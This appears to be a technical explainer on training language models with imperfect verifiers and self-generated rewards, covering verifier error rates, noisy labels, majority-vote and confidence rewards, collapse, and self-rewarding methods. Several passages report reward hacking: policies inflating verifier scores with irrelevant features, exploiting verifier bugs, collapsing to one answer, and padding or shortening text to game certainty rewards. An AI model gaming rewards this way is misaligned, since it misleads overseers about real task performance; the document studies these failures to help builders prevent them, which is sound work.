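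Model-based verifiers, which are language models that check an answer against a reference, lean toward accepting. But there are exceptions, as these measurements from the survey show, with J calculated from the two rates:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
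| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on calibration data | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last two have similar values of J but pose different risks. The reward model would mainly reject good answers, while the language-model verifier would accept many more wrong answers for a policy to learn from. A low average error rate also doesn't guarantee that a verifier is safe to train on. Responses with no content raised the average false-positive rate of two judges, to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the survey found that larger judges were not reliably safer.

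A proof checker is the strictest of these verifiers. If Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. Leaving a condition out of a theorem may make it trivially true, and a policy can then earn full reward for a valid proof of the wrong statement. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that were impossible to prove.

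Sometimes no verifier can certify a correct answer, but simple checks can rule out many wrong ones. A timetable that puts one teacher in two rooms at once is wrong, though one without clashes may still be unusable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training on such checks and treating a rejection as much more reliable than a pass. Where the constraints are hard to write as code, the method uses a language model to look for specific errors rather than to judge the whole answer correct.

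### The dispute over noisy rewards

Two 2026 papers have contradictory titles. In one, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs while corrupting the test results. Each time a problem came up in their main experiment, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, flipped every result in that group of rollouts.

A full flip turns every above-average reward into one equally far below average. If A is the clean signal and flips occur with probability p, the average signal is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. Both error rates equal p, so this is again J times A. For Qwen3 8B, late validation scores stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean score of 0.890 for flip rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9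 points to a gain of 1.8. Scores fell substantially at 40%.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers instead. They took a set of mathematics problems that earlier researchers had labelled with a model's own mistakes, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, and about the same as when the reward depended only on formatting.

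These labels cause trouble because they match mistakes the model already tended to make. As a result, the model earned an average reward 149% higher than on clean data and became more certain of its answers sooner. This is self-confirmation, even though the labels stayed fixed throughout training. On a question with such a label, J is negative because every correct answer fails and some wrong ones pass. But J across the whole dataset can still be above 0.8 when 10% of the questions have wrong labels.

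The dispute is therefore mostly about two kinds of error: those redrawn at every encounter and those that persist. Plesner and colleagues used the first kind in their controlled experiments, which they state don't model a verifier's persistent blind spots. Their tests with real model verifiers are consistent with Zhu and Kang's results. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's best score was 0.871, against 0.900 with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the best score was 0.704, and the policy's score on the real tests later fell while its reward from the verifier kept rising.

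Zhu and Kang found the same problem with ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the original labels were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. A training method designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably close the gap, because such methods are designed for random errors.

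Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, under a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the original model. In another, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. How the errors are spread matters too. At a 10% flip rate, Plesner and colleagues got lower scores when they flipped results for individual rollouts instead of whole groups, though they ran few repeats.

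A rising benchmark score doesn't show that a verifier is good enough. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for models from other families. One explanation is that the test was in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems. A builder can train a second copy of a model on random rewards to see how much of the improvement would happen without the verifier.

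### Why some false positives spread

Real test suites contain systematic errors, but these don't always lead to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with weak test suites in three model families, and the share of reward going to false positives did not grow in any of them. Accuracy on held-out problems also stayed within a margin set in advance. But in one run, close to half of the reward for programs that slipped through the tests went to programs with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated in tasks that an audit could identify beforehand, so an average over all tasks would have hidden them.

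Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible reason why some leaks spread and others don't. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. They kept the nominal false-positive rate constant and varied whether each problem had its own accepted wrong answer or several problems shared one.

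Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each of the 64 problems. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all of them, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and rose far more at a higher learning rate. The results differ because one set of weights handles every problem. When the verifier rejects a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer less likely on all of them, including the one where it would pass. A wrong answer that passes on every problem is never rejected, so training doesn't make it less likely in this way. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect.

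Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a verifier with both kinds of leak. Each repair removed the same number of accepted wrong answers, so a simple count would rate them equally. Removing the shared answer left the model 98.7% accurate, compared with 90.9% after removing the scattered ones, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference. The model had only about 100,000 parameters and the team planted the leaks, so the result is a reason to look for shared errors in larger systems but does not show how much harm they would do there.

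A verifier can also do damage by ranking answers badly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program used ten features, such as the user's role, and had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the team could calculate exactly which features decided each case. They trained the model against seven kinds of degraded verifier and scored every rollout with an exact verifier.

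One degraded verifier checked whether the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to list more features. In one run the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average. A verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every rollout full marks, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

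Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. It was 0.208 for the verifier that ignored irrelevant features and 0.504, no better than chance, for the one that checked only the decision. A language-model judge had a selection error of 0.090. Early in training, it scored explanations too high on average but ranked them well, and the model trained on it matched the exact-reward runs by the end of training. For methods that compare rollouts within a group, correct ranking matters more than correct scores.

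The team concludes that verifiers that overrate answers do more damage than those that underrate them when the same amount of misranking reaches the training updates. Random noise also did damage. When the verifier had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, true scores ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, about as low as with the verifier that ignored irrelevant features. In ten repeat runs on other setups, that verifier did between 0.017 and 0.096 of damage, compared with 0.218 originally, and in three of those runs the damage was within the margin of error. This kind of audit can identify risky verifiers but can't predict how much harm they will do.

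### Checking a verifier before training

The audit should start with outputs from the policy to be trained, using the training tasks and sampling settings, because a verifier's published error rates were measured on another model's answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers had a false-positive rate of 32% on a weaker model's answers and 83% on a stronger model's.

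Next, people or a much more careful check should label a random sample of these outputs without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Suppose they label 400 rollouts and find 100 correct and 300 wrong. The verifier has rejected 10 of the correct ones and accepted 90 of the wrong ones. The estimates and their 95% intervals are then:

- false-negative rate: 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 17%
- false-positive rate: 30%, with an interval of about 25% to 35%
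- J: 0.60, with an interval of about 0.52 to 0.68.

The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts, is easily confused with the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. The verifier in this example accepts 90 correct rollouts and 90 wrong ones, so half of the rollouts an agent would learn to imitate in fine-tuning are wrong.

The intervals assume that the rollouts are independent, but several attempts at the same problem often fail for the same reason. One study of answer checkers found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight. With that correlation, 400 rollouts, eight for each of 50 problems, would carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. Taking one attempt at each of 400 problems is better. The labels also need checking, as Zhu and Kang's examples of correct answers marked wrong show. A second person can check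 them by labeling part of the sample independently.

A clean sample doesn't prove a verifier has no errors. If the verifier makes no mistakes on 100 wrong answers, its false-positive rate could still be about 3%. A sample of 200 wrong answers has a 13% chance of missing a style that appears in 1% of them. Finding rare errors takes a deliberate search, known as fuzzing, in which the builder feeds the verifier many altered answers and looks for wrong verdicts.

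Builders can test a verifier for false positives by making correct answers wrong, and for false negatives by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning. The test should also include empty, cut-off and badly formatted answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends running a permissive and a stricter version of the verifier on the same answers and inspecting the cases where they disagree. In its experiments on mathematics, structured tool calls and code, automated search exploited realistic verifier bugs to produce outputs with high rewards but low correctness. The share of fuzzed answers that pass is not an estimate of the false-positive rate, because the policy may never write most of them. Builders should report the two figures separately.

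The builder should then look for features that the false positives share, such as a format, a length, a phrase or the same wrong answer to many problems. Suppose 12 of the 300 wrong answers share an unusual layout and all 12 pass, when a 30% false-positive rate would predict about four. Anyone who tries enough features will find some coincidences, so the builder should collect new answers with that layout and test them. If they pass too, the builder should check how often the policy uses the layout and whether answers that use it are worse than usual. A feature that was both common and associated with worse answers led to collapse in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues.

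Such a feature needs fixing before training, even if J is high. If the repair also makes the verifier reject some correct answers, that is often acceptable, since a policy can usually learn despite some false negatives. But if the verifier rejects every correct answer to some kind of question, the policy has nothing to learn from on those questions. After the repair, the builder should repeat the fuzzing and measure both error rates again on new outputs.

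The last step is to do a short pilot run and repeat the same measurements on the partly trained policy's outputs. In the near-miss experiment, the false-positive rate rose from low to almost 100% in about 50 steps, so even a brief pilot would have revealed the increase. A pilot will miss slower changes, so the audits have to continue during training.

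## Using agreement or confidence as the grade

A builder with no answer key, test suite or proof checker can still derive a reward from the model's own behaviour. One way is to sample several answers to a question and reward the ones that agree. Another is to reward answers that the model wrote with high confidence. Neither method measures whether an answer is correct. They work only to the extent that agreement or confidence correlates with correctness, and training can weaken that correlation.

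### How the two rewards work

For a majority-vote reward, the model writes N answers to one question and a program extracts the final result from each. The most common result becomes the label. Each rollout then receives

r = 1 if its result matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

If 7 of 16 rollouts end in "42" and no other result appears more than 4 times, those 7 score 1 and the other 9 score 0. The idea is that correct solutions all reach the same result, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The program must be able to check whether two results match, so the method suits numerical problems better than essays.

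Certainty rewards are based on the probabilities that the model gives to its own words, not on a vote. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting with four certainty rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). In the table, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each sum or product runs over those tokens.

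| Reward | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Π π(token) | Probability of the whole answer |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log π(token) | Average log-probability of the chosen tokens |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H | How little the model hesitates between tokens |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π) | How far the model's predictions are from a uniform guess |

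Here π is the model's probability distribution for the next token, H is its entropy, U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. All four rewards rise as the model becomes more confident in its output, even when that output is wrong.

### Why the rewards can be right when the label is wrong

Some rewards can still be correct when the majority label is wrong. Suppose none of 16 answers is correct and the most common one appears 3 times. Those 3 rollouts earn a reward they shouldn't. The other 13 earn 0, as they would with an answer key, so 13 of the 16 rewards are correct.

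Real votes can also produce mostly correct rewards. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared majority-vote rewards with rewards from an answer key on 636 questions that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, got right only some of the time. The two rewards differed on only 7.5% of responses.

But this kind of accuracy can be misleading. GRPO, the training method described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. In the example the average is 3/16, or about 0.19, so the 3 rollouts with the popular wrong answer get +0.81 and the other 13 get −0.19. An answer key would have given all 16 rollouts a reward of 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. With the vote, the model learns to prefer one wrong answer, even though 81% of the rewards were right.

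The rewards are also accurate here only because the wrong answers are scattered. If training concentrates them until 12 of the 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, only 4 rewards are still correct. When some rollouts give the correct answer but are outvoted, J is negative for that question, as it was with the fixed wrong labels in the previous section.

### How voting sharpens a model

He and colleagues worked out what happens when a model trains on its own votes round after round. They start from a common training objective, which maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the current policy. The best new policy multiplies the probability of each rollout by e^(r/β) and then rescales everything to add up to 1. Since r is 1 for rollouts that match the vote and 0 for the rest, only the matching rollouts gain. If p is the total probability of the majority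 answer, one full update changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the correct answer has 0.35, and various other answers share the remaining 0.25. With β = 1, three full updates give:

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
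| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The model began almost evenly split and ended up giving a wrong answer nearly every time. If the correct answer had started at 0.40, the same three updates would have taken it to 0.93. This process, called sharpening, makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. It can raise accuracy a lot when individual attempts are often wrong but the correct answer usually wins the vote.

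He and colleagues prove that the policy eventually gives only the answer that won the first vote, assuming that this answer wins every round and that each update raises its probability. They argue that the first assumption holds if the number of samples is large enough, but in a close contest that number can be very large. With the starting probabilities above, the correct answer would win roughly 3 in 10 votes of 64 samples, and if it won early, training would push the model toward it instead. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that on some questions the label may change when the model draws new samples.

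The theorem also simplifies real training. Its fixed rate of convergence fits full updates like those in the table, but a real training step makes only part of such an update. The calculation also measures the penalty from the latest policy, so each round sharpens an already sharpened model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 0.64.

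### What happened when models trained on their own votes

The first results were encouraging. In *TTRL*, which is short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without showing them the answers, then tested them on the same questions. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 26.8% to 35.0%. A few scores fell slightly, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B's on graduate-level science questions, which went from 29.1% to 27.7%.

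These gains were larger than sharpening alone would produce. Wilson and colleagues report that before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 questions. If training had only made the model give its original majority answer to each question more often, its accuracy could not have exceeded 66.4%. Zuo and colleagues found that the model's individual answers reached 83.4% accuracy after training, so training on some questions must have improved its answers to others.

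In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested longer runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems, using 32 answers per problem for the vote, and measured its accuracy on separate competition problems. With each training set, accuracy peaked at about double the original model's. With two of the sets, the peak roughly matched the best result from training with correct answers.

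On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained with the correct answers kept improving. As the self-trained model's accuracy collapsed, its majority-vote reward and its distance from the original model suddenly rose. Its responses had turned into nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The same collapse happened on the smaller MATH set when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

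A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the highest possible majority-vote reward, because its answers always match. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. The example is hypothetical, but Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model behaved in much the same way.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same DAPO problems and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Training on majority votes at first matched training on correct answers, and sometimes beat it, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes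 through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. The probability reward made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores about 0.00003. The two entropy rewards made the model repeat itself, because they are averages that a model can raise by adding predictable text. If an answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, adding 150 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, raises its average log-probability from −0.22 to −0.06 without changing the result.

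To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces preferences, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. This result fits the sharpening account well, though it comes from one small model and a certainty reward rather than a vote.

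The number of training problems also made a large difference. He and colleagues ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. Training on the 40 problems of a competition test was also stable, and it improved accuracy on both that test and a different one. This may be why test-time training has looked safer than training on large datasets.

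Training on a small set of problems remained stable even when the votes were mostly wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was incorrect and had more than 40% of the votes. Training made the model settle on those wrong answers, but its accuracy on two separate competition tests improved. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally and leaves most of its reasoning intact.

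How well majority voting works as a reward also seems to depend heavily on what the model can do before reinforcement learning begins. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining, and only on mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting did work for a small Llama model after the team fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, and it worked better still with further pretraining on mathematics.

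He and colleagues propose using the collapse to measure that starting ability. They recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards matched the true rewards. Across seven models, those that reached this step later also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers, and the test used about a fifth as many tokens as that training. Checking how many rewards match requires knowing the correct answers, although the team describes the test as needing no labels.

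They also compared confidence with a grade that involves some checking. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, finding a solution is hard but checking one is easy. Models rewarded according to their own verdicts on their solutions reached higher accuracy than models rewarded for low entropy. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. One base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so the method isn't dependable for every model. The results do suggest that a self-assigned grade is more useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

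### Why more problems can bring collapse

Sharpening treats each question separately, so it can't explain why a model would start giving the same answer to every question, or why this happens only with large training sets. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on all the questions sharing one set of weights.

The model begins with a single question that has two possible answers, A and B. The policy chooses A with probability p, and each update draws three answers and rewards the majority. Ding measures the average push on the log-odds of A, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). If all three answers are A, the push is 1 − p upward. If all three are B, it is p downward. In the simplest training method, the pushes from two-to-one splits cancel out on average. The overall drift is therefore

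p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The drift is zero when p is 0.5, since neither answer has an advantage. It rises to 0.048 when p is 0.6, peaks at about 0.096 when p is 0.79, and falls to 0.043 when p is 0.95. A small lead therefore grows faster and faster until the model is about 79% sure of an answer, and then more slowly.

Suppose there are N questions, and the model leans toward answer A on half of them and B on the other half. Some of the model's weights affect only one question. Others move every answer in the same direction, such as a general preference for a certain number or format. At first the pushes on these shared weights cancel out, because half are toward A and half toward B. But random sampling will leave a slight tilt, say toward A. The tilt strengthens the push from questions that lean toward A and weakens the push from those that lean toward B, so it grows. It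 stops growing once the model gives its preferred answer more than 79% probability on most questions.

The outcome depends on which happens first. With more questions in the training set, each one comes up less often and takes longer to settle, while the shared weights learn from all of them. The tilt therefore has more time to grow, and if it grows large enough, every question ends up with the same answer. Ding estimates the number of questions at which this begins to happen as

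N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)]).

Here λ is the coupling, or how strongly the shared weights affect each question, and δ is the size of the initial tilt. F(a) is the drift at the initial confidence a, measured in log-odds, and F* is the maximum drift of 0.096. An initial confidence of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62%, which gives a drift of 0.0576, and ln(0.0962/0.0576) is about 0.514. With a seed δ of 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Collapse should then begin at

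- about 580 questions if the coupling is 0.1, since 3.00 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 580
- about 146 questions if the coupling is 0.2, since 3.00 / (0.04 × 0.514) ≈ 146.

Doubling the coupling divides the safe number of questions by four. These figures are close to the range where He and colleagues found the change from stability to collapse, but that is because of the values chosen for the example. Nobody has measured the coupling in their language model.

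Ding's simulations of this simple system agree well with the formula. At a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, collapse became more likely than not at about 536 questions. Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered this point from 5,750 questions to 60. When initial confidence was above 79% on every question, no run collapsed, even after much longer training. However, the formula depends partly on the simulations, because Ding fitted it to them to estimate the size of the initial tilt (about 0.02) and an extra constant that the short formula leaves out.

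Evidence from an actual neural network is more mixed. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, to decide which half of a six-digit number has the larger digit sum. The training used correct answers briefly, then majority votes. Collapse was more common when there were more training problems or when the starting model was less confident. Ding also built a version that couldn't shift all its answers in the same direction. It never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding restored a shared bias. This is good evidence that shared weights can cause collapse.

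Predicting when collapse would happen was much harder. Ding's best prediction, based on measurements taken just before the majority-vote training, was on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The theory assumes that the coupling stays fixed, but it changed in some of the networks as they learned. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the formula is less useful for choosing a safe number of problems than for understanding why large training sets are riskier.

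### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues defend majority voting by arguing that a single wrong label has little effect, because each update combines the results from many questions. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

Whether wrong labels do harm depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. The sum of 100 equal-sized errors is about 10 times as large as one error if they point in unrelated directions, but 100 times as large if they all point the same way. The useful part of the signal shares a direction across questions, so in a large enough batch it outweighs errors that point in unrelated directions.

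To test this, the team calculated the updates that majority votes and correct answers would produce from the same responses. They compared the directions of the two updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1, within the margin of error, for all five Qwen and Llama models they tested. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

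They then deliberately introduced errors, comparing random errors with errors based on response length at the same rates. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct rewards left the direction of the update unchanged, as the theory in the previous section predicts. Reversing 20% by a rule based on response length lowered the cosine to 0.29. Reversing about 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

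This helps explain how a model can improve on questions where the majority vote is wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and tested it on hard problems outside its training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

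Training on correct answers still worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, it had raised the share of MATH-500 problems where the majority answer was correct from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for votes. The gap was smaller for the accuracy of single answers, which rose by 26.2 percentage points with correct answers and 23.7 with votes. Much of what the model learned from votes was to give its majority answer more reliably.

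These findings don't contradict the reports of collapse, because Wilson and colleagues studied about 20 steps of training, whereas the collapses on DAPO took hundreds. They also found that errors from successive steps shared a small common component and added up slightly faster than chance would predict, and this shared error could grow over a longer run. Their results support using majority votes for short runs with large, varied batches, and being more cautious about training on the same questions repeatedly.

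### Whether the gains come from the votes

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes. As described earlier, even random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose original training data may have included the test. Shafayat and colleagues used this model for all their experiments, and it improved the most on AIME 2024 in the main results of Zuo and colleagues. Contamination could also make the votes look better than they are. If a model has partly memorized the answers, the correct one will tend to win the vote, and training will make the model recall it more often.

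Weak starting scores may also explain some of the gains. Rahman and colleagues cite research suggesting that some studies report lower baselines than the models can achieve, which exaggerates the benefit of training. A base model may know how to solve a problem but fail to put its answer in the required format, and almost any training that makes it more consistent will raise its score. Zuo and colleagues found that voting raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 60.5% to 80.5% on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues started with the instruction-tuned version of that model, and voting raised its score only from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training it on correct answers with GRPO produced the same score. The two teams used different test settings, but the comparison suggests that much of the 20-point gain could have come from ordinary instruction tuning.

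There is also evidence that votes carry information. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, majority-vote updates pointed in the same direction as updates from correct answers, while updates from random rewards had no consistent direction. Zuo and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family, including a rise from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024 for a Llama model that had already learned to reason at length. But that test has only 30 questions, so its scores are less precise than they look.

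Majority voting can probably help, but results on well-known mathematics tests with Qwen models probably overstate how much. To check, a builder can use questions newer than the model's original training data and compare the trained model with a copy trained on random rewards, as before. The comparison should also include the starting model, with a good prompt and enough room to finish its answers. Only improvement over both the random-reward copy and the starting model is evidence that the votes helped.

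### Signs of failure

The clearest warning is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy falls on held-out questions with known answers. Both figures are needed, since the majority-vote reward also approached 1 in He and colleagues' stable run with 32 problems, where the answers remained mostly correct. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to decide when to stop training, and keeping the model version that scored best on it. With 200 held-out questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 10-point fall would be distinguishable from sampling noise but a 2-point fall would not.

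Builders can also look for trouble in the answers themselves:

- The same final answer becomes common across unrelated problems. A program can count how often the most frequent answer appears in each batch and compare this with the start of training.
- Responses become much shorter, as happened with the probability reward.
- Responses fill up with repeated phrases, as happened with the entropy rewards.
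- The model suddenly moves much further from its original version, as it did when the model of Shafayat and colleagues collapsed.

These signs are useful when labels are scarce, but a model can fail without showing them. Ding added a reward for keeping the two possible answers balanced. This stopped the small Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the task. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how voting can also make a popular mistake more common on individual questions, and proposes giving more weight to answers that an outside tool has checked. The batch may still look varied and well written while this happens, so a builder who relies on votes needs some questions with known answers.

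## Using a language model to judge its own answers

Essays, summaries and most medical advice have no single final answer to vote on. For these tasks, a builder can ask the model to read each answer and score it against written criteria. The score depends on what the answer contains, not just on how often or how confidently the model gives it. But self-confirmation is still a risk, because the same model writes and scores the answers.

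### How self-rewarding training works

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B and two sets of seed data. One contained 3,200 human-written answers to instructions. The other contained 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote these judgements, but the judge still began with some human supervision, because the team kept only judgements that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

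Each round of training then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times against a rubric, and a program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the program discards them.
5. The model trains on the pairs, and the new version writes and judges the answers in the next round.

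The rubric adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. An early version of the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when given this prompt, but on only 26.6% when given a prompt that described five levels of quality instead. The second figure is below chance, presumably because tied scores counted as disagreements.

The training step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises −log σ(m), where

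m = β · [log(π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π₀(y_l))].

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the policy at the start of the round, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The push on each pair is β(1 − σ(m)). At the start of a round π equals π₀, so m is 0 and every pair gets the same push of β/2.

The judge's scores don't appear in this formula, so a pair that scored 5 and 1 initially gets the same weight in training as one that scored 4.1 and 4.0. If the judge adds a point to every score, the pairs stay the same, so inflating grades brings no reward, unlike in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition. The judge does harm when it ranks answers in the wrong order.

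GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on 9.9% of AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts after the seed training, 15.4% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.4% after two. When the model acted as judge, its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although it received no new judging examples. Far stronger models have since replaced these, but the experiment showed that a judge can improve while it shares weights with the policy.

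The loop relied partly on another model, Claude 2, which helped decide when to stop training in each round. The average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rates. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, however, the researchers also preferred the later versions, as GPT-4 had. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were smaller, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 57.5% to 53.1%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and proposes judging each step of a solution separately.

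*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but its theory defines the reward as the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The guarantees therefore apply more directly to the certainty rewards in the previous section than to rubric scores.

### Why the gains level off

After the initial training on seed data, the judge in this method improves only as a side effect of the model learning to write better answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added direct training for the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the same model, now acting as a "meta-judge", compared the judgements in pairs and chose which was more accurate. These choices became preference pairs for training the judge.

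The method also limited answer length by choosing the shortest of the high-scoring answers and rejecting the longest of the low-scoring ones. If the best answer to a prompt scored 5, the worst scored 3 and the control setting was 0.4, scores of at least 4.2 counted as high and scores of 3.8 or less counted as low. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters over four rounds.

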